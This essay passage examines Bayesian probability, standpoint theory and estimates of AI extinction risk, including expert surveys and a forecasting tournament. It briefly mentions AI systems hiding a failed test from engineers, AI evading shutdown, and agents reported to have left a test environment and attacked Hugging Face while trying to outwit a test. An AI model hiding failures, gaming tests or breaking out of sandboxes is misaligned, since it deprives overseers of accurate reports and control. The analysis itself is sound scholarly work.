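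## Bayesian probability and situated knowledge: the Situated Bayes papers

Cremer and Kemp showed how a forecaster's values can enter an estimate through the definition of the event. Even if forecasters agree on a narrow definition, such as AI killing every human before 2100, they will still give different probabilities. Under subjective Bayesianism, a leading account of probability, this need not mean that anyone has made a mistake. Its proponents treat every probability as some person's credence, and they allow people with different histories to start from different figures, provided that everyone responds to new evidence consistently.

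A probability of this kind comes from a particular person, which is much of what Haraway asked for. In *Situated Bayes*, Schindler, Klumbytė and Fuller (2025) ask how far Bayesian probability resembles situated knowledge. The three, a mathematician, a researcher in information technology design and a media scholar, wrote the article to introduce a special issue of *Computational Culture*, a software studies journal. The issue grew out of a 2023 workshop at Goldsmiths, University of London. They discuss Bayesian method in statistics and machine learning but not AI catastrophe, so applying their argument to p(doom) means extending it.

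### How evidence moves a probability

Bayes' theorem is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 per cent corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. If *D* is the claim that a catastrophe is coming and *E* is a new piece of evidence, then

P(D | E) / P(not D | E) = [P(D) / P(not D)] × [P(E | D) / P(E | not D)]

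where the upright bar means "given". The left-hand side is the odds after seeing the evidence. To find them, a person multiplies their starting odds, which express their prior, by the likelihood ratio. That ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

A sceptic who starts with a 1 per cent probability of catastrophe and a worrier who starts with 30 per cent might agree that some new evidence is ten times likelier if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The sceptic's odds then go from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of 10/109, or about 9 per cent. The worrier's odds go from 3:7 to 30:7, or about 81 per cent.

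| | Sceptic | Worrier |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 1% | 30% |
| After evidence ten times likelier if a catastrophe is coming | 9% | 81% |
| After evidence a thousand times likelier if a catastrophe is coming | 91% | 99.8% |

The worrier and the sceptic interpret the evidence in the same way, yet the weaker evidence widens the gap between their probabilities from 29 to 72 percentage points. The worrier's odds stay about 42 times the sceptic's throughout. The stronger evidence brings their probabilities together only because neither can go above 100 per cent.

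Bayesians often answer worries about priors by pointing out that enough shared evidence will swamp them. This works well for drug trials, where results keep arriving, but poorly for human extinction, because the most telling evidence might come too late for anyone to use. For now, forecasts depend heavily on the priors people start with. Given evidence a thousand times likelier under catastrophe than without it, someone who started at LeCun's upper limit of 0.01 per cent would reach only 9 per cent, while someone who started at Bengio's 20 per cent would reach 99.6 per cent.

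### Where Bayesian method resembles situated knowledge

Schindler and colleagues find a likeness between Bayesian probability and situated knowledge, beginning with the prior. A prior can represent someone's existing experience, and statisticians use techniques called elicitation to help experts express what they know as probabilities. Schindler and colleagues suggest a feminist reading of "expert" as the person with epistemic privilege on the issue. Priors could then represent the experience of people whom modellers usually ignore. Because modellers have to write their priors down, the method might also make it easier to hold them to account.

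Schindler and colleagues also like the way Bayesian method replaces one answer with many. To illustrate this, they took the ten most common words in the issue's nine other articles and compared each word's total count with the number of articles in which it appears. "Machine", for instance, occurs 132 times in seven articles, and "probability" 331 times in eight. An ordinary regression finds the one straight line that best fits the ten points. The line looks authoritative, although no law determined the contributors' word choices. A Bayesian regression gives a probability distribution over possible lines. They drew 500 of these, most sloping upwards but at visibly different angles, and argued that the single line loses its authority among them.

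The same example has a problem that they do not discuss. They knew only that the line had to start above zero, so they chose a prior that rules out negative heights. But that prior also gives a starting height above 2 a probability of only about 5 per cent. The ordinary regression line starts at a height of about 4, while the Bayesian lines start, on average, at about 1. With only ten words as data, a prior that seemed to assume almost nothing changed the result substantially. Harding worries about assumptions like this, which look too innocent for anyone to examine.

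An outsider can spot the problem only because Schindler and colleagues published their priors. Someone who gives a p(doom) of 10 per cent has usually not said how much of that figure came from their prior.

Schindler and colleagues see a further likeness in the Bayes factor, the standard Bayesian measure of evidence, which they call context-specific and relative. This comparison is weaker. They describe the Bayes factor as a ratio of posteriors, the probabilities people hold after seeing the evidence, but statisticians define it as a ratio of likelihoods. The sceptic and the worrier end with very different posteriors but agree completely on the likelihood ratio, so the Bayes factor is the part of the calculation that people with different priors can most easily share.

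### Where the method leaves the situation behind

Schindler and colleagues also call Bayes' method "non-situated", because the same abstract formula can be applied in different contexts, such as earthquakes and word counts. Their 500 lines all lie on one grid, and the axes determine in advance what the lines can represent. Schindler and colleagues borrow the sociologist John Law's phrase "One World World" for a picture of the world that supposedly has room for every other picture. The graph leaves out anything that can't readily be turned into a number.

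The same applies to a survey of p(doom). It can record 1 per cent from one person and 30 per cent from another, and plot thousands of answers side by side, but a respondent who thinks the question is badly put can only leave it blank.

Schindler and colleagues also doubt that researchers could write their own social position into a prior. Researchers would have to know themselves well and give each part of their background a numerical weight. They would also risk treating identity as fixed, when Haraway insisted that a person's position is many-sided and changing. Schindler and colleagues still think the exercise might be worthwhile, since the difficulty of translating a situation into numbers can be instructive. People who use Bayesian methods in machine learning mostly avoid the question by choosing "noninformative" priors, which are supposed to be more objective, or by treating the prior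 as a way to keep a model's parameters within a sensible range.

One of their historical observations favours the forecasters. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who formalised the same principle independently of Thomas Bayes, contrasted God's complete knowledge with the frailty of human knowledge. Schindler and colleagues regard this as the inverse of Haraway's god trick, because Laplace and Bayes invoked an all-knowing God to show how little people know. On that reading, someone who gives a probability is admitting that their view is incomplete. The charge of claiming to see everything from nowhere would then fit a person who is certain that AI will or won't kill us better than one who says 10 per cent.

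Two other articles in the issue examine the work people do around Bayes' formula. Christopher Lawless writes about assault investigations and DNA evidence. Schindler and colleagues read his article as showing that the institutions in which people make a Bayesian calculation affect what they can learn from it, and can bring in prejudice and unspoken norms. Krystin Unverzagt and her colleagues studied a Bayesian model of how pollutants move from land to water. They traced how the modellers turned vague, varied things into single definite quantities, and how they could have done so differently.

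The lead article ends with a research agenda, and Schindler and colleagues say they do not want to fully resolve the contradictions between Bayesian and feminist approaches. One question they leave open is whether Bayesian methods can handle an object of study that changes. A Bayesian can keep updating on new observations, but usually assumes that the thing being observed stays the same. This matters for Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI, which stayed roughly the same while the kind of machine he had in mind changed.

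### One event, two readings

The sceptic and the worrier agreed about what the evidence meant, but people often don't. For example, two readers who both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent might disagree about what it means when they learn that an AI company's system hid a failed test from the company's engineers.

The alarmed reader thinks there was a 50 per cent chance of hearing such news by now if a catastrophe is coming, and only 5 per cent if it isn't. That likelihood ratio of 10 moves the odds from 1:9 to 10:9, raising the probability from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent. The unmoved reader puts both chances at 50 per cent, reasoning that companies in a hurry will produce stories like this whether or not anything worse follows. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 10 per cent.

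They had the same prior, saw the same news and calculated correctly. They disagree only about how often such events happen when no catastrophe is on the way. That depends partly on how ordinary institutions behave, including how often firms release systems that misbehave, who finds out, and whether anybody acts. A welfare claimant whose benefits an automated system wrongly cut off may know more about this than an AI researcher does.

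A critic should be careful here, though, because that knowledge could raise or lower the estimate. The claimant might tell the alarmed reader that organisations hide failures all the time, which would bring the likelihood ratio down towards 1 and lower the estimate. Or the claimant might say that nobody acts on complaints until it is too late, which is a reason to raise it.

Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, distinguishes two ways a marginalised position could help people, by giving them more evidence or better habits of judging it. In Bayes' theorem, better habits of judgement should affect the likelihood ratios, and extra evidence from the past should affect the prior, because a person's prior today is mostly what they concluded from everything they had seen before.

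A standpoint could therefore explain some of the gap between 1 and 30 per cent, if the sceptic and the worrier had lived through different things. But it need not explain any of it, because people with similar backgrounds could also disagree about what to compare AI with. One may compare it with earlier technologies that people learned to manage, and the other with what happened to animals when a cleverer species arrived. The later gap of 72 points, between 9 and 81 per cent, needs no separate explanation, since both forecasters read the evidence identically and the gap follows from their different starting probabilities. A critic who saw only the later figures might wrongly suppose that social position had made them read the evidence differently.

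Bayes' theorem does not cover what may be a newcomer's most useful contribution, a possibility the forecaster had not considered. A Bayesian spreads probability over a list of possibilities, and Harding expects people in marginal positions to ask questions that would add to the list. Suppose a forecaster has thought only about a sudden rebellion by machines, and a clerk in a public agency describes how an office comes to depend on a system that nobody can any longer switch off. Without stating a percentage, the clerk has given the forecaster a new route to catastrophe. The forecaster must now move some probability to it from the other possibilities, but Bayes' theorem gives no rule for how much.

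This does not entitle forecasters to leave such matters to other people. Outsiders can acquire a standpoint, as Tilton (2024) also argues in *That's Above My Paygrade*, so a forecaster who has listened to the clerk can use what the clerk knows.

### Formal models of standpoint theory

Two philosophers have built models that make the idea of epistemic advantage more precise. One of them, Saint-Croix, wrote a dissertation, *Non-Ideal Epistemology in a Social World* (2018), that treats standpoint theory's claims as hypotheses about how social position affects access to evidence. She represents that evidence with neighbourhood semantics, a technique from logic. Her later paper, *Privilege and Position* (2020), responds to critics who complain that standpoint theorists never explain how a standpoint confers its benefits.

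The logic represents a piece of evidence as the set of possibilities it leaves open. Suppose a system has failed, and the cause must be its design, its data or its operators. One source rules out the operators, which leaves design or data. Another rules out the design, which leaves data or operators. Only someone with access to both sources can conclude that the data were at fault. The logic keeps the sources separate, even when they conflict, whereas a single probability blends them.

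Saint-Croix argues that people who occupy a standpoint are experts on what the evidence supports. She prefers this to saying that they already have the relevant knowledge. Her expert would be someone whose likelihood ratios deserve a good deal of trust, so the claimant who corrects the alarmed reader is close to an example. If she is right, an inquiry has an epistemic reason to include such people, as well as any moral one. The model clarifies the claim, but it can't show that a particular group has this expertise about AI.

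Wu (2022), in *Epistemic advantage on the margin*, instead began by asking whether marginalised people could have better beliefs solely because they cannot safely ignore the powerful, while the powerful often ignore what marginalised people tell them. The article is also the first chapter of her dissertation, *Those Who Know Better* (Wu, 2023).

Her simulated people have to work out which of two options is better. Everyone knows that option A succeeds half the time, so trying it gives them no new information. Option B is either slightly better or slightly worse, and in fact it is better. Each person starts with a random credence that B is better, tries whichever option they currently favour, and updates by Bayes' theorem on their own results and on results that others share. If B's success rate must be either 0.6 or 0.4, someone who is 70 per cent confident that B is better and sees it succeed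 once multiplies odds of 7:3 by 1.5 and arrives at 78 per cent.

In the model, members of the dominant group update only on one another's results, while members of the marginalised group update on everyone's. Wu ran each version 10,000 times, varying the number of people from 3 to 18 and B's success rate from 0.51 to 0.8. The marginalised group reached the truth more often and faster than the dominant group.

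That is expected, since the marginalised group had more information. But it also reached the truth more often than people in a community where everyone listened to everyone, except in problems so easy that the community settled them within about three rounds. B sometimes does badly at first by chance, and everyone in a community that shares everything may then abandon it and never learn that it was better. In Wu's divided community, the dominant group hears less, so it changes its mind more slowly and keeps testing B for longer, and the marginalised group can learn from those tests. The divided community as a whole found the truth less often and more slowly than the fully sharing one.

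Wu also modelled a dominant group that discounts the marginalised group's results rather than ignoring them. She used Jeffrey conditionalisation, which lets a person update on evidence they don't fully trust. With the discount set halfway, the person at 70 per cent would rise to about 74 per cent instead of 78. In this model, both groups found the truth equally often, but the marginalised group still found it sooner.

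These results are hard to apply to p(doom) because the agents in Wu's model can keep pulling the lever and seeing what happens, which nobody can do with human extinction. The results may apply better to parts of the question that do give feedback, such as how often organisations catch a faulty system in time. Wu offers the model as one possible way in which a marginalised group could come to know more, and warns that it does not cover people who have no access to the dominant group's evidence. In a discussion of the work with Wu in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Kevin Zollman, whose earlier network models Wu adapted, addressed the problem of how to tell when such a model fits a real social system.

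In Wu's model, the advantage comes from a one-way flow of evidence. Wu notes that the same mathematics describes industrial scientists who read academic research and keep their own findings secret. An AI company with a large private laboratory fits that description quite well, so on this model it would gain the advantage that standpoint theorists attribute to the marginalised, and for the same reason. A critic who uses the model against the forecasters therefore has to show which way evidence flows between the forecasters and the people they leave out.

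### Can anyone state a probability without making a value judgement?

Social position also affects what people care about. When Fuller announced the special issue on a mailing list, Stalder (2025) replied that people underrate how subjective it is to decide when a probability is high enough to act on. He wrote that a 20 per cent likelihood might be enough to place an advertisement, but one would hope that hiring software required a much higher one.

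Philosophers have argued about such thresholds since Richard Rudner published *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* in 1953. He argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We should want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this problem inductive risk. If Rudner is right, scientists cannot do their job without making moral judgements.

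Richard Jeffrey, after whom Wu's updating rule is named, replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should give the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave decisions to the people who face the consequences. A batch of vaccine might be pure enough for cattle but not for children, so a scientist who simply "accepted" that it was pure would serve one of those users badly.

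In this attractive view of what a p(doom) is for, the forecaster supplies the probability and a government weighs the consequences, so only the government makes value judgments.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that someone who reports a probability of 10 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that 10 per cent is the right figure, so the same problem comes back. A Bayesian can answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it, much as being cold is different from concluding that one is cold. This seems correct about the belief but less convincing about the report, because a person who gives a minister a figure has decided that they have thought about it long enough and that the figure is fit to use.

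Heather Douglas moved the argument to an earlier stage of research in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She used the example of studies on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Between 1978 and 1990, pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times and counted different numbers of tumours. Each count required a decision about whether to classify borderline slides as cancerous. Including them risks needless regulation, and leaving them out risks exposing people to a poison. These judgements shape the data before anyone calculates a probability. An ideal Bayesian could give each slide its own probability and carry the uncertainty through to the end, but real scientists make far too many such choices to do this for all of them.

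Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg extended the point to climate models in 2010. They argued that modellers' past decisions about what to predict first, such as global temperature before rainfall, still affect how uncertain today's estimates are, and that nobody can now isolate this effect. AI risk estimates could have a similar problem if researchers have worked out some routes to catastrophe in much more detail than others.

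In 2012 Katie Steele raised an objection that applies even to a scientist with exact beliefs. Advisers have to translate their beliefs into whatever scale their audience uses, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's verbal categories, and the translation can err towards alarm or reassurance. On a scale of factors of ten like Ord's, someone whose credence is 3 per cent has to report either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10, and may reasonably ask which mistake would do more harm.

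The best-known recent defence of value-free science is probably Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). Betz recommends that scientists hedge a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it, for example by giving a range and stating the assumptions behind it. They then don't need to judge how serious an error would be. A forecaster could follow this advice by saying that the probability of catastrophe lies between 0.1 and 50 per cent. Few people would object, but a government whose threshold for action was 1 per cent would learn very little. Hedging protects the scientist's neutrality partly by leaving the hard judgement to somebody else.

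This debate gives critics only limited support. Douglas later distinguished between letting values influence how much evidence is enough, which she thinks is unavoidable, and letting them replace evidence, which she rejects. Douglas could defend a forecaster who rounds 3 per cent up to 10 because ignoring a real danger would be worse than a false alarm, especially if the forecaster explains the adjustment. A forecaster who says 30 per cent because governments ought to act has broken Douglas's rule. In both cases the remedy is to ask how the forecaster arrived at the figure, which doesn't require abandoning numerical forecasts.

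### Whose number it is, and who should believe it

A subjective Bayesian accepts much of the standpoint critique, including its premise that the estimates rest on judgement and much of its premise that judgement varies with a person's position. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of subjective Bayesianism, wrote that probability does not exist, meaning that it exists only in the minds of the people who hold it. His followers already accept that a person's 10 per cent estimate is only their own, so pointing this out is not an objection to their view.

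Objective Bayesians concede less. They believe that a given body of evidence fixes one correct prior, often with the help of a rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when nothing favours one over another. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. If the future contains either a catastrophe or no catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 50 per cent. If it contains extinction, permanent rule by machines or neither, the probability is 67 per cent. Because somebody has to choose the division, an objective Bayesian who presents the result as the figure everyone should hold is much more exposed to Haraway's charge.

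The remaining dispute with the subjective Bayesian is over how much authority the number should have for other people. If Ord's 10 per cent is a consistent expression of his beliefs, nothing yet follows about what a minister should believe. She has her own prior, and on Bayesian principles she should treat "Ord says 10 per cent" as one more piece of evidence. Its likelihood ratio is how much more likely a careful philosopher would be to say this if the danger were real than if it weren't. If she starts at 2 per cent and thinks the ratio is 10, she should go up to about 17 per cent. If she thinks that people who go into this field were mostly worried beforehand, and would publish worrying figures either way, her ratio might be 2 or less, and she should stay below 4 per cent.

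The standpoint critic and the Bayesian are asking the same question here, since the narrow background the critic sees in forecasters is a reason for a lower likelihood ratio. That background matters even more when the minister hears from several forecasters. Ten independent experts, each with a ratio of 2, would together raise her probability from 2 per cent to about 95 per cent. Ten experts who all learned their view from the same few books should raise it little more than one of them would.

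## Expert surveys and a forecasting tournament on AI extinction

The minister in that example can only guess how alike her experts are, but researchers have some evidence. Since 2016 they have collected estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe from groups of people, and in 2022 one team paid two very different groups to argue with each other for months. If estimates depend on the forecaster's position, the groups' estimates should differ. If they differ only because the groups have heard different arguments, a long discussion should bring the estimates closer together.

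### What machine-learning researchers answer

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that surveys people who publish at the leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the size of each of the four surveys so far, and separate write-ups give the medians.

| Responses collected | Researchers | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
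| 2016 | 352 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% |

The rows are not all based on the same question. The 2016 figure, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), is the median estimate of the chance that machines able to outdo people at every task will have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with human extinction as the example. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports the same median for the same question six years later, and notes that Zhang and colleagues got 2 per cent with a similar question. The 2023 and 2024 medians are for a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

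The median answer doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered the general question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent but a mean of 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. A journalist can therefore report a risk about three times as high by citing the mean instead of the median. IFLScience reported the 5 per cent figure but called it the mean.

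The wording of the questions also affected the answers. In 2023 every respondent got two questions about outcomes like extinction, and there were four versions in all. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three versions produced a median of 5 per cent and one produced 10. The version with the higher median was about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. That is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more probable than the outcome from AI in general. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the group given the specific cause had a higher median than the group given the general question. Naming a mechanism seems to make the outcome easier to imagine. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the share of researchers who gave at least a 10 per cent chance also varied with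 the wording, from 38 to 51 per cent.

AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580. The mean answer to the general question was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent. Across three versions of the question combined, 51 per cent of the 1,489 answers were at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent were at least 25 per cent.

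The median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent in fourteen months, but the mean rose by only about two points. People like round numbers, so answers bunch at 5 and 10. The median therefore tends to be 5 when slightly fewer than half of respondents say 10 per cent or more, and 10 when slightly more than half do. In 2024, 51 per cent did, so a small change of opinion, or a slightly different set of respondents, could account for the whole increase in the median.

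The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, a far smaller group. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 9.7 per cent expected AI to have an extremely negative long-term effect on humanity, while 48.5 per cent expected a fairly or very good one. These are shares of people who think an outcome is likely, so they can't be compared directly with the probabilities above.

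### Who replies, and who writes the question

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its survey in 2024 did not reply. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the previous edition, which had a response rate of 15 per cent. A reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the invitation.

The objection could matter a great deal. If researchers with a p(doom) of at least 10 per cent were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the 51 per cent in the latest edition would correspond to only about 26 per cent of the researchers invited. The team checked for such bias in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. That is reassuring about traits the team could look up for people who had not answered, but p(doom) is not one of them.

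Portfolio notes that the sample also probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade admits that the interviewees are not representative, since it found them through its own contacts and members of safety teams are over-represented. When the conversation turned to marketing, Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her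 because an AI laboratory pays her. Harding asks for this kind of self-examination, which a survey that reports only percentages cannot record.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the question itself, arguing that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens to cause it. A forecaster can reply that respondents were free to write zero, and some did, but the choice of question clearly affects which danger looks important. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 which scenarios over the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern, 83 per cent chose the spread of false information, 77 per cent large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46 per cent powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which 3 per cent named existential risk as their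 main concern when the question was open.

These results are compatible, since someone can think there is a 10 per cent chance of human extinction and still worry more, day to day, about deepfakes, though that would be slightly odd. The results also fit Harding's claim that a community's assumptions show up in its questions before they show up in its answers. AI Impacts chose to measure extinction, and the resulting figure now stands for what AI researchers think.

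### What goes with being worried

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey intended to explain the disagreement. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. Despite its title, the paper's survey produced no probability estimates. It asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements about AI risk from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

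| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who work on AI safety answered quite differently from the other two groups, whose answers were similar. Field also found one cluster of respondents who see AI as a controllable tool and another who see it as an agent that could escape control. Those who see it as a tool tend to want advanced AI sooner and to be less familiar with AI safety terms.

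Field puts most weight on differences in how well respondents knew the terms used in AI safety research. Some 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. The term refers to the prediction that AI systems with almost any goal will pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" well, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research.

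Unfamiliarity with safety concepts may explain some people's scepticism, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that answer. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have a reason to read about safety. Field surveyed about ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey. The result also depends on which terms are used to measure knowledge. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic who wrote the questionnaire could have concluded that fear of AI comes from not knowing how the systems work.

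Field also tested whether reading an argument changes people's minds. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the final part, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also tested only five minutes of reading, and a fairer test would give people months to argue and some incentive to do so.

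### Four months of paid argument

In tournaments held during the 2010s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that some people without special expertise, now called superforecasters, are reliably better than others at forecasting world events. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of the experts, 65 specialised in a particular danger, such as AI or nuclear war, and 15 in extinction risk in general. Ezra Karger and colleagues described the tournament in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023).

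Participants first made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in teams that mixed the two. The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would be resolved within a few years, and they gave prizes for persuasive explanations. For questions about 2100, which they could not score in time, they rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say. This gives participants a reason to take such questions seriously, and it encourages accuracy if other people's careful forecasts tend towards the truth. But if those forecasts share an error, participants earn just as much for predicting the error.

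The two groups ended far apart on AI. These are their median forecasts for 2100.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction is about eight times that of the superforecasters. It is still below Ord's 1 in 10, though his estimate also covers futures in which people survive but lose control. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about nuclear war. Four months of discussion hardly moved either group towards the other, although the experts knew more about AI and the superforecasters had better forecasting records.

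Readers who learned of the tournament second-hand could easily miss this disagreement. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says only that an earlier tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century "near 3 per cent". That is the experts' median, and it leaves out the superforecasters, whose disagreement with the experts was the tournament's most interesting finding. The god-trick charge fits quite well here, because two groups gave different answers and readers got a single figure attributed to a "tournament".

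### A closer look at the disagreement

One explanation for the disagreement is that participants had not tried hard enough to understand each other. In spring 2023 the institute therefore recruited 22 people from opposite ends of the debate and asked them to work out together why they disagreed. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The 11 "concerned" participants, all experts in relevant subjects, gave a median chance of 20 per cent that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median among the 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, was 0.12 per cent.

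Again, neither group changed its views much. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that participants had failed to engage with one another or to understand the opposing arguments. They also doubted that the disagreement was mainly about the next few years, since the two groups expected fairly similar things to happen by 2030.

Participants were asked to look for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's forecast for 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would narrow the twenty-point gap between the two groups by about one percentage point. The rest of the disagreement concerned what would happen after 2030 and what each group treated as the normal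 state of the world. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that a claim of imminent extinction needs very strong evidence. The concerned participants thought that making something cleverer than humans is dangerous on its face, and that whoever calls it safe should provide the evidence.

The two groups hold different priors, and further facts about AI systems affect these only slowly.

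In July 2026 OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to an investigation described by SMARTmania, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test worked and outwit it. A concerned participant might see this as the early sign they had feared. A sceptic might reply that the agents were trying to pass a test, and that people discovered and investigated the attack within weeks. It would be useful to ask the same 22 people about the attack and see how much each of them changes their forecast.

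The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed much less when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and counted a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics gave 30 per cent and the concerned participants 40. For the narrower event and the nearer date, the concerned figure was more than 160 times the sceptical one. Many of the sceptics evidently do expect AI to cause harm, but expect it to come slowly or to stop short of a permanent catastrophe.

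### How the forecasts have done so far

In 2025 the institute scored forecasts on 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Across all 38, it could not distinguish the accuracy of the superforecasters from that of the experts.

Both groups had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. These are the average probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems achieved.

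| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each row, the experts had given the actual result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Each of these multiples is a likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' picture of AI progress. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence. But the same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all four, so together they should count as little more than one piece of evidence, with a ratio of perhaps 3 or 4.

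This evidence is about how fast AI would improve, but the argument about extinction depends on more than speed. A person could have foreseen the Olympiad result exactly and still think it very unlikely that a mathematically gifted machine would kill everyone. The superforecasters have also changed their minds about speed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028. The median expert expected this by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected the slowest progress, but on this question they expected faster progress than the experts. Feedback can evidently shift a group's forecasts even after months of argument have failed to.

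### Profession, training and social position

These results are good evidence that estimates vary between groups, but much weaker evidence for the critic's premise that judgement varies with social position, because the groups differ mainly in occupation and in how their members learned to forecast. Field's survey compared professions and collected no personal information. The tournament compared people with a record of accurate forecasts to people with expert knowledge. A superforecaster and an AI researcher may well have similar incomes and social standing, and neither is likely to have had an automated system cut off their welfare payments.

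A critic who relies on Haraway can count this as support, because Haraway includes a knower's instruments and technical position in the situation that shapes knowledge. Someone trained to start from how often things have happened in the past will compare AI with a long line of technologies that did not kill everyone, and that skill produces a partial view. But standpoint theory is about people's places in a system of power, which neither the tournament nor Field's survey measures.

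In the 2016 survey, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outdo people at every task within about 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it to take about 74. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* offers no firm explanation. The difference is large, and it is between groups with something like different social locations. But the forecasts were about when machines would surpass people, not how dangerous they would be, and the two continents differ in many ways besides power.

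The tournament's organisers also asked whether participants had ever attended an effective altruism meetup. About 42 per cent of the experts had, against 9 per cent of the superforecasters. This supports the suspicion that the expert estimates come partly from one community, but it can't show whether people worry because their friends do or joined the movement because they were already worried.

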